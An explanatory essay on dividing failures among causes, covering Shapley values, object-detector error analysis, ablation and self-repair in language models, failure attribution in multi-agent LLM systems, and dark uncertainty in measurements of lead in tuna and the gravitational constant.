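Some critics argue that the difficulty lies deeper than a shortage of data. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, was responding to geneticists who divided the variation in human traits into components. The argument against a unique share has four steps:

1. When causes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others. Repairing the retriever removes 80 failures with the present writer and 180 with a perfect one.
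2. A cause's share is supposed to measure the difference the cause makes, so it has to assume some state of the other causes.
3. Nothing about the system itself makes one of those states the correct one to assume.
4. The system therefore has several equally real differences for each cause, and nothing about it picks out one of them as the share.

Analysis of variance, the method Lewontin criticised, adds another difficulty because it divides up the variation in a particular population. If every field gets the same amount of fertiliser, fertiliser explains none of the variation in yield between fields, even if the crop would do badly without it. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and argues that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes and that a different measure is better.

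Epidemiologists accept that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. They define an *attributable fraction* as the share of cases that would not have occurred without an exposure. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people with neither of two exposures, 5 in 10,000 with only the first, 10 with only the second, and 50 with both. Among people with both exposures, removing the first would prevent 80% of cases and removing the second would prevent 90%. These fractions add up to 170% because removing either exposure would prevent many of the same cases.

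The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a company can reasonably measure the retriever's effect with its current writer in place, which gives 80. But if the builders also measure the writer's effect with the current retriever in place, the two shares add up to 180 and leave out the 100 failures that need both repairs. Making the shares add up to the joint effect requires a rule for allocating the interaction. The argument does not apply when there is no interaction, because each repair then has the same effect whichever is made first.

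### A share for a stated decision

A cause's share can still be well defined for a particular decision, because the decision determines what to assume about the other causes. If the builders can afford only one repair this year, they should compare the 80 failures one repair would prevent with the 100 the other would prevent, and take the costs into account. If they have already ordered a nearly perfect writer, repairing the retriever will prevent almost 180 failures once the new writer arrives.

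Dividing a penalty for the 280 failures between the two components' suppliers is a different kind of decision. Under Shapley values, they would pay for 130 and 150 failures. If the contract assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, the retriever's supplier would pay for 180 and the writer's for 100. Neither rule is factually wrong, so the suppliers should agree on one before they see the numbers.

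This reply to Lewontin's argument works well when people do state the decision. A percentage in a report that mentions no decision remains ambiguous.

### The order of corrections in object detectors

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a toolkit for analysing programs that find and label objects in photographs. It measures total performance by *mean average precision* (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the classes of object, on a scale from 0 to 100. It sorts mistakes into six types, such as a wrong label, a badly placed box, or a detection where there is no object. For each type, it corrects all such mistakes and recalculates mAP.

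An object can have both a wrong label and a badly placed box. An earlier toolkit counted such cases as labelling errors, so it overstated labelling errors and understated placement errors. Bolya and colleagues put these cases in a separate category.

The older analysis tool for COCO, a standard set of photographs, corrects one type of error after another and keeps each correction in place. The gains add up to a perfect score, but the size of each gain depends on the order of the corrections. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the positions of background errors and labelling errors, the apparent contribution of background errors fell drastically and those of all other types rose. Other researchers had used the same kind of sequence to conclude that background errors were by far the most important type, a conclusion Bolya and colleagues call dubious.

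The order of corrections matters because precision does not rise linearly as false detections are removed. Suppose a detector makes 50 correct detections and 50 false ones, so its precision is 50%. Removing 25 of the false detections raises precision to 67%, a gain of 17 points. Removing the other 25 raises it to 100%, a gain of 33 points, about twice the first gain.

A simpler version of the analysis has just two types of error, false detections and missed objects. The table shows its results for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector that scored 58.1 mAP for outlining objects.

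| Order of corrections | Gain from removing false detections | Gain from removing missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| False detections first | 15.9 | 26.0 |
| Missed objects first | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| Each on its own | 15.9 | 17.8 |

Fixing each type of error separately recovers a total of 33.7 of the missing 41.9 points. The other 8.2 points, about a fifth of the loss, come from the interaction between the types. Whichever type is fixed last looks more important because its gain includes the interaction.

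A stricter overlap requirement can make the interaction much larger. TIDE normally accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least 50% (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). In another test of Mask R-CNN at that threshold, the interaction was 17% of the missing score. At a threshold of 90% it was 51%, and the contribution of labelling errors fell from 3.3 points to 0.2, even though the detector's labels had not improved. At the stricter threshold, a box with the wrong label usually overlaps the true one too little as well, so correcting the label is no longer enough to make the box acceptable.

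Bolya and colleagues prefer separate corrections because developers work on one kind of error at a time and never finish with it. No developer starts improving labels from a state in which every box is perfect. One could object that no developer reaches a perfect correction of a single type either, but for small improvements separate effects are indeed the better guide. If the builders of the question-answering system fix a random fraction p of the retriever's faults and q of the writer's, they remove about

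80p + 100q + 100pq

failures. With p and q both at 20%, that is 16 + 20 + 4 = 40. The interaction contributes only a tenth of the improvement, whereas it contributes more than a third when both repairs are perfect. Taking 20% of the Shapley values would give a forecast of 56, which is far too high.

Even with the order settled, the type of an error may not show which component caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that, in the detectors it examined, the mistakes TIDE classes as bad placement came mainly from the component that classifies objects. This can happen if a detector generates a well-placed box but gives a badly placed one a higher score. A developer who saw a large entry for placement might then work on the wrong component.

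### What the Shapley axioms justify

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the joint effect.
- A component that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
- Two components that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
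- If the builders combine two sets of questions, the shares for the combined set are the sums of the shares for each.

This is a good argument for Shapley values when someone needs to divide a whole and accepts all four conditions. The suppliers who share the penalty might well accept them.

Although it satisfies these conditions, a Shapley value does not predict how many failures a repair will remove. In the question-answering system, the retriever's value is 130, but repairing it removes either 80 failures or 180. The shares add up to the joint effect by construction, so their agreement with the total is uninformative.

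They also do not determine what counts as a component, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose the retriever consists of a search program and a ranking program, and that removing any of the retriever's failures requires repairing both. If the builders list these as separate components, each gets half of the 80 failures and a third of the 100 that need every repair, or about 73. The retriever's combined share rises from 130 to 147 and the writer's falls from 150 to 133, so the retriever replaces the writer as the larger source of failures even though the system has not changed.

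### A hospital model in a new region

Shapley values can also explain why a model performs worse after deployment. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) simulated such a drop with a model that predicts whether intensive care patients will die. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They removed many of the older patients from the training data so that one cause of the drop would be known.

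The components are parts of the process that generates the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages, or the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age and background. The joint effect is the change in the model's error when all the parts change from Midwestern to Southern. The researchers estimated the effect of changing only some parts by giving more weight to the Midwestern records that resembled the desired mixture. This works only if every kind of Southern patient also occurs in the Midwestern data.

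The researchers measured error by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). It was 0.0366 higher in the South. The Shapley value for the change in ages was 0.0108, or 29.5% of the increase. They then added data on older Midwestern patients and retrained the model. Its error in the South fell by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern data alone or on the merged data from both regions, probably because there were so few Southern patients.

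The method found a planted cause, and acting on the result helped, which is better evidence than most attributions have. This is weaker evidence about the other 70% of the rise, whose true causes were unknown. The match between 29.5% and 36.6% is also only approximate. Retraining can change how the model uses every input, so the repair does more than cancel the change in ages.

The shares also depend on a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts Y from X. All of the lost accuracy should be attributed to X if X influences Y and the average of X shifts, but to Y if Y influences X and the average of Y shifts, even though the formula for the lost accuracy is the same in both cases. Researchers generally cannot determine the direction of influence from data alone, so Zhang and colleagues had to supply the diagram themselves. *ShapShift*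 (2026) describes several later methods, including some that separate changes in the inputs from changes in how the outcome depends on them.

### Networks that compensate

Interactions are a particular problem inside a language model, where removing one part can change what the others do. Each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to a logit. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers remove that output and let the later layers respond.

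McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. To remove an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because the damage could spread. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often added more to the correct answer, and some of the last layers, which normally push down the leading token, did so less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer there that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would seem to contribute only about 0.3 in an ablation.

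McGrath and colleagues ask whether the answer should then be attributed to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. An ablation budget would tend to give both small entries. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main circuit, the group of parts that seems to produce the answer in the intact network, and then testing which remaining parts have become important. Some of them had seemed weak before the removal. Removing a main part and its backup together can therefore do more damage than the two separate removals added together. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also reports sizeable interactions between components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

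Causes can also have a smaller joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in cells. When researchers removed pairs of related features, the joint effect was typically 74% of the sum of the separate effects. They then tested all seven combinations of features in each of eight groups of three and found that the overlap grew. This is probably because removing different features disturbs many of the same later features.

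Compensation is also too irregular for a simple correction. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads (parts of attention layers) from several families of models while the models read ordinary text. Later parts of the models compensated in every family, but incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes they overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

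Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. If a head's output makes the total larger, removing it makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. For one head, replacing its output with zeros triggered this amplification on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, while replacing it with outputs from other text did so on 91% of them.

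Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything is being repaired. They argue that the apparent response is a fixed reaction that is present all the time:

response = own output + γ × strength of the signal

Here γ is a constant for each unit. If a layer adds 10 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that the layer adds, removing the layer also removes the subtraction of 7, so the logit falls by only 3. The later unit follows the same rule throughout, although the result looks like 70% compensation. In four models from different families, 68 of the 81 later units and directions that the researchers examined followed such a rule.

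The two explanations predict different responses to partial changes. A backup that acts only when a layer fails would do little if researchers weakened the layer by 10%, while a constant counterweight would respond in proportion. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer has added, even in an unmodified model. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a layer's output, the next layer's opposition rose or fell roughly in proportion, which favours the counterweight. But when they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes added a little of the missing content itself, especially early in the network. Either a backup or a counterweight with some output of its own could do this. Patrawala and colleagues caution that a model never meets such extreme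 changes in training or normal use.

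## Finding the failing step in language-model agent systems

Component replacement works best when a system has a few components that run in a fixed order. Many newer systems instead consist of several *agents*, language models that plan, search the web, run code and message each other in an order that varies by task. A single run can take more than a hundred steps. Replacing each step in turn would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually start from the record of a failed run and try to find where it went wrong. Identifying the component or step responsible for a particular failure is called *failure attribution*.

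### The decisive step

Much current research uses a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In this setup, one agent acts at each step of a failed run, and a mistake is *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. The task is to identify which agent made the earliest decisive mistake and at which step.

Suppose the question-answering system now has planner, searcher, writer and checker agents. A user asks for a city's population in 2010. At step 3 the searcher copies the figure for 2020, at step 6 the writer repeats it, and at step 7 the checker approves it. Correcting any of these steps could fix the answer, so all three qualify, and the rule picks the earliest, step 3. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the step where a problem becomes visible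 may only be a consequence of an earlier step. If two separate mistakes would each ruin the answer, no single correction is enough and no step qualifies.

To test whether a step is decisive, the builders have to replay the run from that step. They need to restore the messages, files and web pages as they were at the time, which is difficult if a website has changed. They also need a correct version of the step. As in component replacement, this should be something the agent could have produced from what it knew then.

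The definition must also specify what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this also repairs later mistakes, so almost any early mistake would count as decisive. In *Error-Propagation Modeling*, the run continues on its own after the correction, and a later, unrelated mistake can still make it fail.

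Because language models can respond differently each time, one replay per step is not enough. Suppose reruns of a task succeed 20% of the time without any correction. If the builders change five harmless early steps and rerun once after each change, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one change will seem to fix the run. The rule would then pick the earliest of those steps. A fairer test compares repeated reruns with and without the correction. If 14 of 20 corrected reruns succeed and 6 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of about 14. Testing every step of a 30-step run this way would take 1,200 partial reruns.

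*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the checker's job is to catch wrong figures, the run is still recoverable after step 3, so the decisive step is the checker's failure at step 7. Both definitions are reasonable, but they could attribute very different shares of the failures to the searcher. "Inevitable" also needs a threshold, because a language model might catch a mistake in one rerun out of fifty.

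### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs on questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. These runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

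Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion before checking each other's work. The labels are judgments, based on studying the logs, about what a correction would have done.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, averaged over both kinds of log, with and without access to the correct answer.

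These two figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log identified the agent with 53.5% accuracy but the step with only 8.7%, below the 11.6% that random guessing would achieve. Reading one step at a time gave 14.2% for the step but only 32.1% for the agent. On the Magentic-One logs, the best step accuracy in this comparison was 8.8%, or about five runs, and the accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero on the longest logs. However, when GPT-4o read the whole log, its answer was within five steps of the experts' choice in 43% of the Magentic-One runs.

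### Results in late 2026

Results on Who&When have improved considerably, partly through better methods and partly through better models. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps depend on which others and picks a suspect step. A model then estimates how much correcting nearby steps would improve the final answer. The paper compares this method with five others on all 184 runs, using the same six models each time.

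In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer commercial models to find the mistake. Their percentages suggest that they scored only about 63 of the benchmark's short CaptainAgent runs and 28 of its longer Magentic-One runs. The table gives the percentage of decisive steps found.

| Method | Model | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
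|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| One step at a time, with the correct answer | GPT-4o | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| One step at a time | Average of Wang and colleagues' six models | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| DCFA | Average of the same six models | 44.8 | 20.7 |
| DCFA | Best model for each kind of run | 53.2 | 24.1 |
| Direct prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Direct prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
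| Direct prompting | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

DCFA clearly beats reading one step at a time when both use the same six models. On the short runs, a newer model with a plain prompt does about as well as DCFA with the best of the older models. On the long runs, the newer models appear to be ahead, 39.3% to 24.1%, but 39.3% is only 11 of 28 runs and has a standard uncertainty of about 9 points, so part of the lead could be chance. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen its labels in training.

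The strongest models in these tests find the labelled step in about half of the short runs and a little over a third of the long ones. They are better at naming the agent, which Claude Opus 5 did in 67% of the short runs and 82% of the long ones.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small specialised model that scored 81.0% for identifying the responsible agent and 63.3% for identifying the failing step, on a different collection of runs from Who&When. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 32.7% for the step on the same runs, so the specialised training helped a lot on that data. These scores should not be ranked with the Who&When results or taken as evidence of further progress on that benchmark.

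### Information inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small models do so badly at this task. They gave the logs to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained a *linear probe* on each, a simple classifier that scores every step using the model's internal activations. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of the decisive steps in the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. In the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

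The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the prompted model was given no examples. The probe may have learned patterns in this benchmark's labels, such as where the labelled steps tend to occur or which agent tends to take them. A probe trained on only the step number and the agent's name would show how well these patterns alone predict the labelled step.

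A second experiment gives better evidence that the models can use the information. The researchers identified one group of attention heads that tended to focus on the labelled step and another that strongly influenced the model's answer. They then pushed the second group towards whichever step the first group focused on. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs to 30.2%. On the long runs, accuracy reached 10.7%, only one more run correct than with the best prompt. The intervention needs no label for the run being analysed, although the researchers used labelled runs to choose the heads.

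*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations only weakly separate decisive steps from other steps, and trained another model to sharpen the difference. This is compatible with the probe's results. In a log of nine steps, a probe can succeed fairly often with a weak signal because it only has to score the right step above eight others.

The finding may not apply to large models. Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models as only modestly better than the small ones on the long runs, but in their table the commercial models score 25% to 39%, while the small ones score at most 11% with the same kind of prompt. The best commercial model also beat every probe on both kinds of run.

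### When experts disagree

Who&When assumes that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) dropped this assumption in a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. They explained each mark and described what the agent should have done. The researchers kept the experts' disagreements.

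Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, there was about a 48% chance that another particular expert had marked it too.

Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of a good plan. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting in code. Some may also come from oversights or differences in strictness, which look the same in the counts as real differences of opinion. Chen and colleagues report better agreement when each expert had to choose one agent and one step. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

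In and colleagues ranked the steps of each run by how many experts had marked them. They then had each language model analyse the run three times and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them. They compared the rankings using nDCG, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining one analysis from each of three models raised the best score on the long runs to 0.50.

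The researchers conclude that earlier results were poor because of how the benchmarks were designed, not because the models lacked ability. They are right that a single label marks some sensible answers as wrong. But their models were also newer than GPT-4o, and newer models do much better than chance even on Who&When's single labels. A score of 0.44 also leaves plenty of room for improvement, although one expert's list would not match the other two perfectly either. Measuring how closely one expert's list matches the others would give a fairer standard for the models.

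Agreement among the three experts also does not prove that a step caused the failure, because they may all mark a conspicuous mistake that did not affect the answer.

### Reading the record and rerunning the system

Most attribution methods use only the record of a run. This includes DCFA, despite its counterfactual terminology, because a model predicts the result of each correction and nobody reruns the agents. When no single correction would make a run succeed, Wang and colleagues choose the one that reduces the failure most, measured by how similar the predicted answer is in meaning to the correct one. Similarity in meaning is a weak guide when answers are simply right or wrong, as in one of their examples, where the correct answer is a single punctuation mark and the system answered "k".

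Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures, to compare reading the record of a failure with also rerunning the system. Each failure comes with a full record, including the instructions and messages each agent received, and a working copy of the system. They tested a method that searches the record for the decisive step, and a version that also reruns the system from the suspected step to check whether that step was decisive.

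| Method | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Searching the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Searching the full record and rerunning | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full record helped much more than the reruns, which added about seven correct steps out of 220. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs. Some of the errors on that benchmark may therefore come from missing information.

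This comparison probably understates the value of reruns. The method rechecked steps it had already flagged from reading, so it was unlikely to find a cause that reading had missed. It was also scored against the experts' labels, so it would lose a point if a rerun showed that an expert was wrong.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring a diagnosis on whether the proposed change works when the run is replayed. The changed step need not be the earliest cause, so this test is narrower than the decisive-step definition, though probably more useful to someone who has to fix the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, for actually rerunning the system.

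### What attribution errors do to a budget

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence, though weak, that errors in individual labels average out over many runs. When they counted the labels for all the Magentic-One runs, each of their three methods had selected the web-browsing agent most often, as the experts had. But a method that always selected that agent would also have matched the experts on this count.

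In general, the errors do not average out. Suppose a system has two agents, A and B, and A causes 80% of the failures. An attribution method names the right agent 60% of the time, whichever agent is responsible. It correctly blames A for 60% of A's failures and wrongly blames A for 40% of B's:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The resulting budget divides the failures 56 to 44, when the true split is 80 to 20. More runs would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

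The builders can correct the split of failures among agents if they know the method's *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each label when a given agent is responsible.

| | A is responsible | B is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Method names A | a | 1 − b |
| Method names B | 1 − a | b |

Let π be A's true share of the failures and q the share that the method assigns to A. Then

q = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)

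Solving for π gives

π = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With q = 0.56 and a = b = 0.6, this is 0.16/0.2, or 80%.

The correction becomes less reliable as accuracy approaches 50%, because the denominator approaches zero. At 60% accuracy the denominator is 0.2, so any error in q is five times as large in the corrected share, and at 55% it is ten times as large. At exactly 50%, the method splits the failures evenly whatever the true shares are, so no correction can recover those shares.

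The builders also have to estimate a and b from failures that experts have labelled. If the errors in q, a and b are independent, the uncertainty of the corrected share is approximately

u(π) = √(u(q)² + π²u(a)² + (1 − π)²u(b)²) / |a + b − 1|

The table applies this formula to 300 failures, with A's true share still at 80%.

| Accuracy for each agent | Share assigned to A | Uncertainty if accuracy is known exactly | Uncertainty if accuracy comes from 100 labelled failures per agent |
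|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 65% | 6 points | 9 points |
| 60% | 56% | 14 points | 25 points |
| 55% | 53% | 29 points | 50 points |

An unstable correction can also produce impossible values. At 60% accuracy, an observed share of 62% would give A a corrected share of 110%. That observed share is about two standard uncertainties above the expected 56%.

Automatically labelling 30,000 failures at 60% accuracy would still leave an uncertainty of about 20 points, because the extra runs would not improve the estimates of a and b. Experts could estimate A's share directly to within about 3 points by labelling 200 randomly chosen failures. At half an hour each, this would take 100 hours, but the builders would need about as many labels to measure the method's accuracy anyway. A method that is right 60% of the time would add almost nothing to the estimate from those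 labels.

With more than two agents, the same calculation uses a larger matrix:

q = Mπ, so π = M⁻¹q

Here q lists the observed shares, π lists the true shares, and each column of M gives the probability of each label when a particular agent is responsible. The correction becomes unstable if any two columns are nearly alike. For example, a method that barely distinguishes the writer from the checker cannot divide failures between them, even if it identifies the searcher's mistakes perfectly.

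The correction also assumes that the method makes mistakes at the same rates on new runs as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail badly when the method is used on a different benchmark. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to identify faulty agents. Its F1, a score that penalises both missed faulty agents and false accusations, was 74.2 on the benchmark it was trained for and 37.9 on Who&When. Error rates can also change within one system if an agent starts to fail in a way that the labelled sample did not include.

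Even a perfect correction recovers only the shares the experts would have assigned. If the experts tend to blame the most visible mistake, the corrected budget will have the same bias.

### Inspection, ranking and repair

Attribution labels are already good enough to help people decide what to inspect first. A developer who opens a 50-step log at the suggested step loses only a few minutes if the suggestion is wrong. For this purpose, several suggestions are more useful than one, and the results of In and colleagues support collecting them from different model families.

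Ranking the agents by how many failures they cause requires evidence of the method's accuracy for each agent. If there are two agents and the method has the same accuracy for both, above 50%, the agent that causes more failures will receive the larger share of the blame, given enough runs. If the accuracies differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the planner causes 60% of the failures and the searcher 40%, and the method correctly attributes 50% of the planner's failures and 90% of the searcher's. The planner then receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34% of the blame, and the searcher appears to cause almost twice as many failures as the planner.

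An attribution method may be less accurate for some agents than for others. On Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' method found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, but 52% of those in the last third. Early mistakes often concern how to divide up the task, and their effects may appear much later. A budget built from the method's labels could easily undercount the planner's mistakes, so builders should measure the method's accuracy for each agent before they trust a ranking of the agents.

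The labels are much weaker evidence of how much a repair would help. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, observe that most current systems cannot restructure themselves in response to a diagnosis, so a developer has to choose the repair. A decisive-step label concerns one correction in one run, but a repair changes how an agent behaves in every run. A better search agent might avoid several mistakes in the same run, but it might also spoil answers that used to be right, as corrected components can in replacement experiments.

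Suppose the method attributes 200 of the 300 failures in 1,000 tasks to the searcher. The builders can make an early estimate of the gain from a repair by correcting the named step in a random sample of those 200 runs and rerunning each several times. They also need uncorrected reruns for comparison. To measure the actual gain, they have to run the repaired system on all 1,000 tasks, including the 700 that originally succeeded.

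## Unknown sources of error

Replacement experiments and attribution labels can only assign failures to sources that somebody has listed. A missing source may still make the measured total larger than the budget predicts, or make repeated measurements disagree more than their stated uncertainties allow. Measurement scientists have studied these disagreements closely because, unlike the builders of the question-answering system, they usually have no correct answers to compare their results against.

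### Lead in tuna

In one international comparison, laboratories measured the lead in tuna and reported an uncertainty with each result. According to *Dark uncertainty* (Analytical Methods Committee, 2012), the reported uncertainties implied that the results should have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million between laboratories. The observed figure was 0.122, even with outliers discounted. Subtracting in quadrature gives the part that the laboratories had not accounted for:

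√(0.122² − 0.031²) = 0.118 parts per million

The laboratories' budgets therefore explained only about 6% of the variance.

*Dark uncertainty* is scatter between measurements beyond what their uncertainty budgets predict. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, compared budgets built by JCGM's method with the scatter between laboratories using the same analytical method. The budgets were generally much too small. The Analytical Methods Committee cites another study in which the scatter was about 1.5 to 2 times the budgeted uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the sources missing from the budget together contribute 1.1 to 1.7 times as much uncertainty as all the sources it includes.

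The committee's example of a pesticide test shows how a careful chemist can leave out the largest source of error. The formula for the result contains a mass, a volume, the concentration of a standard solution and a ratio of two instrument readings. Their uncertainties combine to about 2%, and scatter between repeated tests might raise the total to 10%. But the formula assumes that the solvent extracts all the pesticide from the food and that none breaks down or evaporates before the measurement. These losses can be very large, and chemists can rarely measure them well enough to include them in the error budget.

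Laboratories often estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed samples, which are easier to analyse than the food that customers send in, so the uncertainty they report is too small. They also have a commercial motive to report a small uncertainty, because customers tend to choose the laboratory that reports the smallest. The builders of the question-answering system would similarly underestimate its fault rates if they estimated them on tidy questions they had written themselves.

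### Sixteen values for one constant

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of gravity everywhere, so every experiment should find the same value. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) examines 16 measurements of G. The median stated uncertainty is 39 parts per million of G, but the standard deviation of the measured values is 163 parts per million, about four times as large.

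Physicists who need a single value have two common ways of allowing for this scatter. They can multiply every stated uncertainty by the same factor, which is 3.6 for these measurements. Or they can add the same extra variance, τ², to each measurement:

total variance of measurement j = uⱼ² + τ²

Here uⱼ is the stated uncertainty, and τ is the dark uncertainty. Statisticians choose τ so that the enlarged uncertainties roughly account for the observed scatter. One standard procedure gives a τ of 84 parts per million. The table shows, in parts per million, how differently the two methods treat the most and least precise experiments.

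| Experiment | Stated uncertainty | Multiplied by 3.6 | With τ added in quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise | 12 | 42 | 85 |
| Least precise | 148 | 534 | 170 |

Multiplication is appropriate if every team underestimated its errors in the same proportion, and addition if the experiments have unlisted errors of about the same typical size. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither method identifies a cause. The size of τ also depends on the assumed distribution, since a heavier-tailed one gives 190 parts per million instead of 84.

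Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods penalise measurements near the consensus as much as those far from it. They propose giving groups of measurements different amounts of dark uncertainty. *Errors-in-variables calibration with dark uncertainty*, by Cecelski, Toman and colleagues, similarly allows calibration data to have either one amount for all laboratories or a separate amount for each. Varying the amount is more flexible, but it favours measurements that agree, and measurements can agree because they share an error. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today.

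### Repeating an experiment with the same apparatus

One way to look for the cause of the scatter in measurements of G is to repeat an experiment whose result is an outlier. According to NIST, Stephan Schlamminger and his colleagues spent ten years repeating an experiment from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. They hung small metal cylinders from a thin strip and measured how far the pull of larger cylinders twisted it. In a second set of measurements, they balanced the pull with an electric force.

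To avoid steering the result towards the French one, Schlamminger had a colleague subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses. He nearly opened the envelope containing the number in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect related to air pressure. When he opened it in 2024, the result disagreed with the French value. The published value of G is 235 parts per million lower, about ten times the uncertainty BIPM had stated for its own result.

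The team did find a source of error missing from the list. Schlamminger told The Debrief that a tiny temperature gradient, acting through the gas left in the vacuum chamber, produces a small torque that nobody had described before. He knows too little about the temperatures and pressures in the French experiment to tell how much the torque affected it, but he thinks it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The team also repeated the measurement with sapphire masses instead of copper ones and got almost the same answer, which is evidence that the material did not affect the result.

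The added uncertainty, by contrast, was quite a good forecast. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, estimated from 15 earlier measurements that uncertainties in this field should be about three times as large as stated. The new NIST result is highly unlikely given the stated uncertainties, but unremarkable after this correction (p = 0.38). This conclusion depends on how Kumar applies the factor, because the results from the experiment's four configurations still disagree if he enlarges only the uncertainty of the average.

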